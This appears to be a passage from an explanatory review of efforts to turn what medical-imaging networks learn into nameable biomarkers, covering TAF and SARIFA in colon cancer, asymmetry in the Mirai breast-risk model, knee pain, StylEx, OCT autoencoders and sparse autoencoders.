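1. A second network, built to judge which images look alike, turned each patch into a list of numbers.
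2. Software grouped patches with similar lists into 200 clusters.
3. The team measured how much of each cluster a patient's slides contained, and used those amounts to predict the first network's score.
4. Three pathologists described sample patches from the ten most useful clusters.

Together, the 200 clusters accounted for 73% of the variation in one validation group and 80% in the other. The ten that the pathologists described accounted for 57% and 61%. One of the ten consisted of out-of-focus patches, so a cluster can be an artefact of the scanner.

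The cluster with the highest average risk score showed small groups of abnormal-looking tumour cells next to fat. Wulczyn and colleagues named this the tumour adipose feature (TAF). The amount of TAF counted by software predicted five-year survival with AUCs of 0.66 in one group and 0.68 in another. Measured by squared effect size, TAF achieved about 64% of the network's separation in the first group and 95% in the second. The best single ECG measurement for a weak heart achieved only 23% of the ECG network's separation. But the bowel cancer network was much less accurate than the ECG network, so it was easier to match.

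People could also recognise TAF. Five of them each judged whether it was present in 200 patches. The two pathologists were right 87% and 90.5% of the time, no better than the three others, who were right 90% to 95.5% of the time. Expertise also gave no advantage to the ophthalmologists who learned to judge sex from the retina.

### Scoring the feature by eye

Recognising TAF in a patch is easier than judging how much of it a whole tumour contains. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023), two pathologists judged the amount of TAF in tumours from 258 patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy, using ordinary microscopes and without knowing the patients' outcomes. The table compares each group with the 138 patients who had no TAF, after adjustment for stage.

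| Amount of TAF | Patients | Hazard ratio, death from any cause | Hazard ratio, death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one place | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| In several places | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

The paper describes the risk as depending on the quantity of TAF, but only widespread TAF was associated with a higher risk. The main planned comparison also counted TAF in several places as "present". It gave a hazard ratio of 1.55 for death from any cause, which was significant, and 1.86 for death from the cancer, which was not (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 3.62). Only 36 patients died of the cancer, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

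The two pathologists gave the same score out of four in 72% of cases, and agreed on whether TAF was widespread in 90% (kappa 0.69). This agreement is about as good as for markers pathologists already use. However, the two had discussed practice cases to align their scoring, and pathologists at different hospitals might agree less.

### The same feature, found without a network

Pathologists in Augsburg, Germany, had independently described a similar feature, which they call SARIFA. A tumour has it if a tumour gland or at least five tumour cells touch fat cells somewhere along the tumour's advancing edge, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024), Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues checked the published patches against this definition, which fitted 67% of 175 TAF patches and none of 125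 patches without TAF. This is good evidence that the network had found a feature of the tumours and not a quirk of the slides from Graz.

The human definition requires direct contact between tumour cells and fat, which is more exact than TAF's requirement that they be near each other, since nobody has set how near. Among 138 American tumours without direct contact, 45 still had TAF, and patients with TAF did not die significantly sooner than those without it. Reitsam and colleagues suggest that direct contact is what matters, though the group is too small to rule out a moderate effect of nearness.

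The evidence on survival is also stronger for SARIFA. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined seven groups with 5,932 patients and found that those whose tumours directly touched fat cells died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of the others (95% interval 1.55 to 2.01). All the studies were retrospective. The result supports the biology behind TAF, but pathologists defined SARIFA without the network.

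The cause is less certain. The 2024 study found that tumours with TAF had higher activity of CD36 and FABP4, genes involved in taking up and carrying fat, which fits the idea that tumour cells feed on the fat beside them. But fat cells use these genes too, and tumours with direct contact also had higher activity of ADIPOQ, the gene for a hormone that fat cells make. Each sample mixed all the cells in a piece of tissue, so the result may only mean that some pieces contained more fat. Measuring gene activity at each position in the tissue could settle this.

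Other clusters may be harder to define. In *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, the cluster most strongly linked to spread to the lymph nodes contained fat, inflammatory cells and a few tumour cells. According to the paper, a cluster may mix several features, so that no precise definition fits every patch.

Measured against the stages described earlier, TAF has a name and a measurement, accounts for much of the network's accuracy, and has been confirmed in a second country. It progressed this far because the signal was confined to particular regions of the image. Software could cut out those regions, group similar ones and show them to pathologists, who already had words for tumour cells and fat. TAF is not in clinical use. In 2024, Reitsam and colleagues knew of no tissue marker first discovered by deep learning that pathologists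 used routinely.

### Comparing the left and right breasts

Mirai is a network that predicts from a mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer in the next five years. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports a C-index of 0.76 to 0.81 for Mirai in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan, but *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* found only 0.63 in Mexican women.

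Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, ran Mirai on collections that showed only one breast. Mirai needs images of both, so they used a mirror image as the second, and Mirai predicted a low risk every time. When they replaced one breast with a mirror image of the other in complete examinations, the predicted risk was again low, even for women with lesions that needed action. Mirai's high scores therefore seem to depend on differences between the breasts. But a perfectly symmetrical pair is unlike any real examination, so the test can't show how much Mirai relies on those differences in normal use.

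To find out, the team built a simpler model, AsymMirai. It keeps the first part of Mirai, which turns each image into feature maps, and replaces the rest with a subtraction. *VMRA-MaR* (2025), a later model based on the same idea, flips the right breast to line up with the left and calculates the difference at each position as

D(h, w) = √(Σ꜀ (L꜀(h, w) − R꜀(h, w))²),

where L꜀ and R꜀ are the values of feature map c in row h and column w. If two maps have values of 5 and 1 on the left and 2 and 5 on the right, the differences are 3 and −4, and D is 5. AsymMirai finds the small window with the greatest difference in each of the two standard views, then averages the two results to get a risk score.

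| Cancer within | AUC, Mirai | AUC, AsymMirai | Share of Mirai's separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.79 | 66% |
| 3 years | 0.72 | 0.68 | 64% |
| 5 years | 0.71 | 0.66 | 56% |

The last column uses squared effect sizes. The two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.70, so AsymMirai accounts for roughly half the variation in Mirai's scores. Some of that agreement may come from the layers they share. Mirai must also use something else, perhaps breast density, which raises cancer risk but cancels out in a subtraction if it is the same on both sides. *Mammo-FM* (2025) trains a model with AsymMirai's design both to imitate Mirai's scores and to predict cancer, which could show more clearly how well asymmetry can reproduce those scores.

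Asymmetry was a known sign before Donnelly and colleagues studied it. *STA-Risk* (2025) describes it as a recognised marker of risk, and *RADIFUSION* (2023) cites earlier models that used it to predict cancer in the short term. Donnelly and colleagues' contribution was to show that it explains much of what an opaque network does.

Asymmetry between the breasts still lacks a simple measurement. AsymMirai marks the area where the breasts differ most, but it compares features that a network learned, so the difference could be a lump, a change in texture or a patch of denser tissue. Two laboratories with different networks would get different numbers. Radiologists can at least look at the marked area and reject a bad reason for an alarm. In three false alarms, they would have found an implant missing from one view, a badly positioned breast and harmless calcium deposits.

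Some of the signal may be cancer that is already there. Both models were most accurate at one year, and AsymMirai was far more accurate when it highlighted the same spot at successive screenings, with a three-year AUC of 0.92 in 183 patients. A spot that stays different across screenings could be a small, undiagnosed tumour. Both models were also less accurate for African American women than for White women, with three-year AUCs of 0.63 and 0.73 respectively for AsymMirai.

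### Knee pain that standard grading misses

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than White patients whose X-rays show the same severity of arthritis. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the standard grading may miss something in the knee.

Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a network on knee X-rays with the patient's own pain score as the label. A network trained instead to copy radiologists' grades would learn to miss whatever they miss.

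Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the racial gap in pain by 9%, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%. The network's score explained less of the gap when the team trained the network on a less diverse group of patients.

The study did not name the feature responsible. The network produces a severity score, but nobody can yet say which change in the bone or joint a radiologist should add to the grading. Networks can also predict race from X-rays, so the score may partly encode race, which would shrink the gap even if the score contained nothing new about knees. To show that it measures more than race, the score must also predict pain among patients of the same race.

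The bowel cancer team's method of clustering image patches might help with the X-rays. Radiologists could then describe each group of similar patches, but the method would fail if the signal lay in the shape of the whole joint.

### Generating images to find a feature

Counterfactual images can show changes that involve a whole image. Lang and colleagues used a method called StylEx to study race in X-rays. A generator redraws images, a search finds the settings that most change a classifier's score, and an expert panel describes the results. The generator receives the classifier's output, and training penalises it if the redrawn image gets a different score from the original. An ordinary autoencoder has no such penalty, which is one reason the redrawn ECGs described earlier lost some of their predictive information.

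The team applied this to eight tasks, using retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. Many of the features were familiar, such as types of cataract and an enlarged heart. Others were artefacts. Underexposed chest X-rays got higher scores for abnormality, and eye make-up raised the score for low haemoglobin. Women are more likely than men to have low haemoglobin and to wear make-up, so the make-up was probably a clue to sex. The panel also identified some plausible features that it could not find in earlier research, including differences between men's and women's retinas.

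StylEx can show eyeliner getting thicker, which is easy to understand, whereas a heat map over the eyelid would not have distinguished make-up from pale skin. But its pictures only suggest hypotheses, so the next step for the new retinal differences would be to define a measurement and test it on new photographs, as Delavari and colleagues did with their 14 hypotheses. One setting of the generator may also change two things at once, and the panel might name the wrong one.

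### Discovery without labels

Every method so far starts with a label, such as survival or pain. In *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* (2020), Waldstein, Seeböck and colleagues instead trained autoencoders without labels on 54,900 OCT scans from 1,094 people with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The first autoencoder described each point on the retina with 20 numbers, and the second reduced the whole scan's 67 million values to another 20.

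Some of the first 20 features matched signs that doctors already measure. One correlated with retinal thickness (0.73) and also picked out pockets of fluid. Another, called a4, matched nothing that retina specialists knew from the literature. It was stronger in people who scored better on two vision tests (correlations of 0.30 and 0.36). It followed the pattern of the large vessels behind the retina, with blank patches near the centre in people with poor vision.

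These patches may not be a new sign of disease. Swelling and fluid in the retina can block light on its way to the vessels behind, so a4 could simply mark where the view is clear. It was weaker in people with more of the known signs, as expected if this is right. One test would be to check whether a4 still tracks vision among people with the same retinal thickness and amount of fluid. a4 has a label and a map but no known anatomical meaning, and the team could not tell at what depth it arises.

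The 20 whole-scan numbers predicted ordinary eyesight slightly better than 21 standard measurements did, with an R² of 0.29 compared with 0.20. The average error was 8.9 letters on an eye chart instead of 9.3, a difference too small to matter to a patient. In 100 outside patients, the R² for the whole-scan numbers fell to 0.21.

Later work has mostly recovered known signs. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that learn what healthy scans look like and flag anything unusual. These methods work best on established markers with strong contrast and clear edges, such as fluid, and have trouble with subtle changes, so they tend to find what doctors have already noticed. The review mentions only two new candidates, a4 and a category from an earlier study that nobody could link to any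 retinal structure.

Clustering whole images has produced more candidates. Holland, Kaye and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*, sorted 46,496 retinal scans into 30 clusters and asked two teams of specialists to describe them independently. Both teams saw clear characteristics in 27 clusters, 23 of which related to macular degeneration. Seven of those 23 were markers in established grading systems. The other 16 were combinations or subtypes that were unknown, only recently proposed or not yet part of any grading system, so fewer than 16 were real discoveries. As with the bowel cancer slides, specialists could describe what the grouped images had in common.

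### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for features inside a trained network instead of in the images. Unlike the autoencoders described earlier, it expands a network's internal values into a longer list, in which nearly every entry is zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|,

where x is the list of internal values, x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the strength of feature i and λ is the price of using a feature. Because only a few features can be active at once, each is more likely to stand for one recognisable thing. Researchers then look at the images that activate it most.

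*Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) applied this to a network trained on mammograms and their written reports. Many of the most active features matched lumps or suspicious calcium deposits that radiologists had marked, and others pointed to confounding factors that influenced the network's decisions. The study did not establish a new biomarker. For that, a feature that matched no known sign would need a definition that people could apply without the network, and then a test in new patients like the one in Monza.
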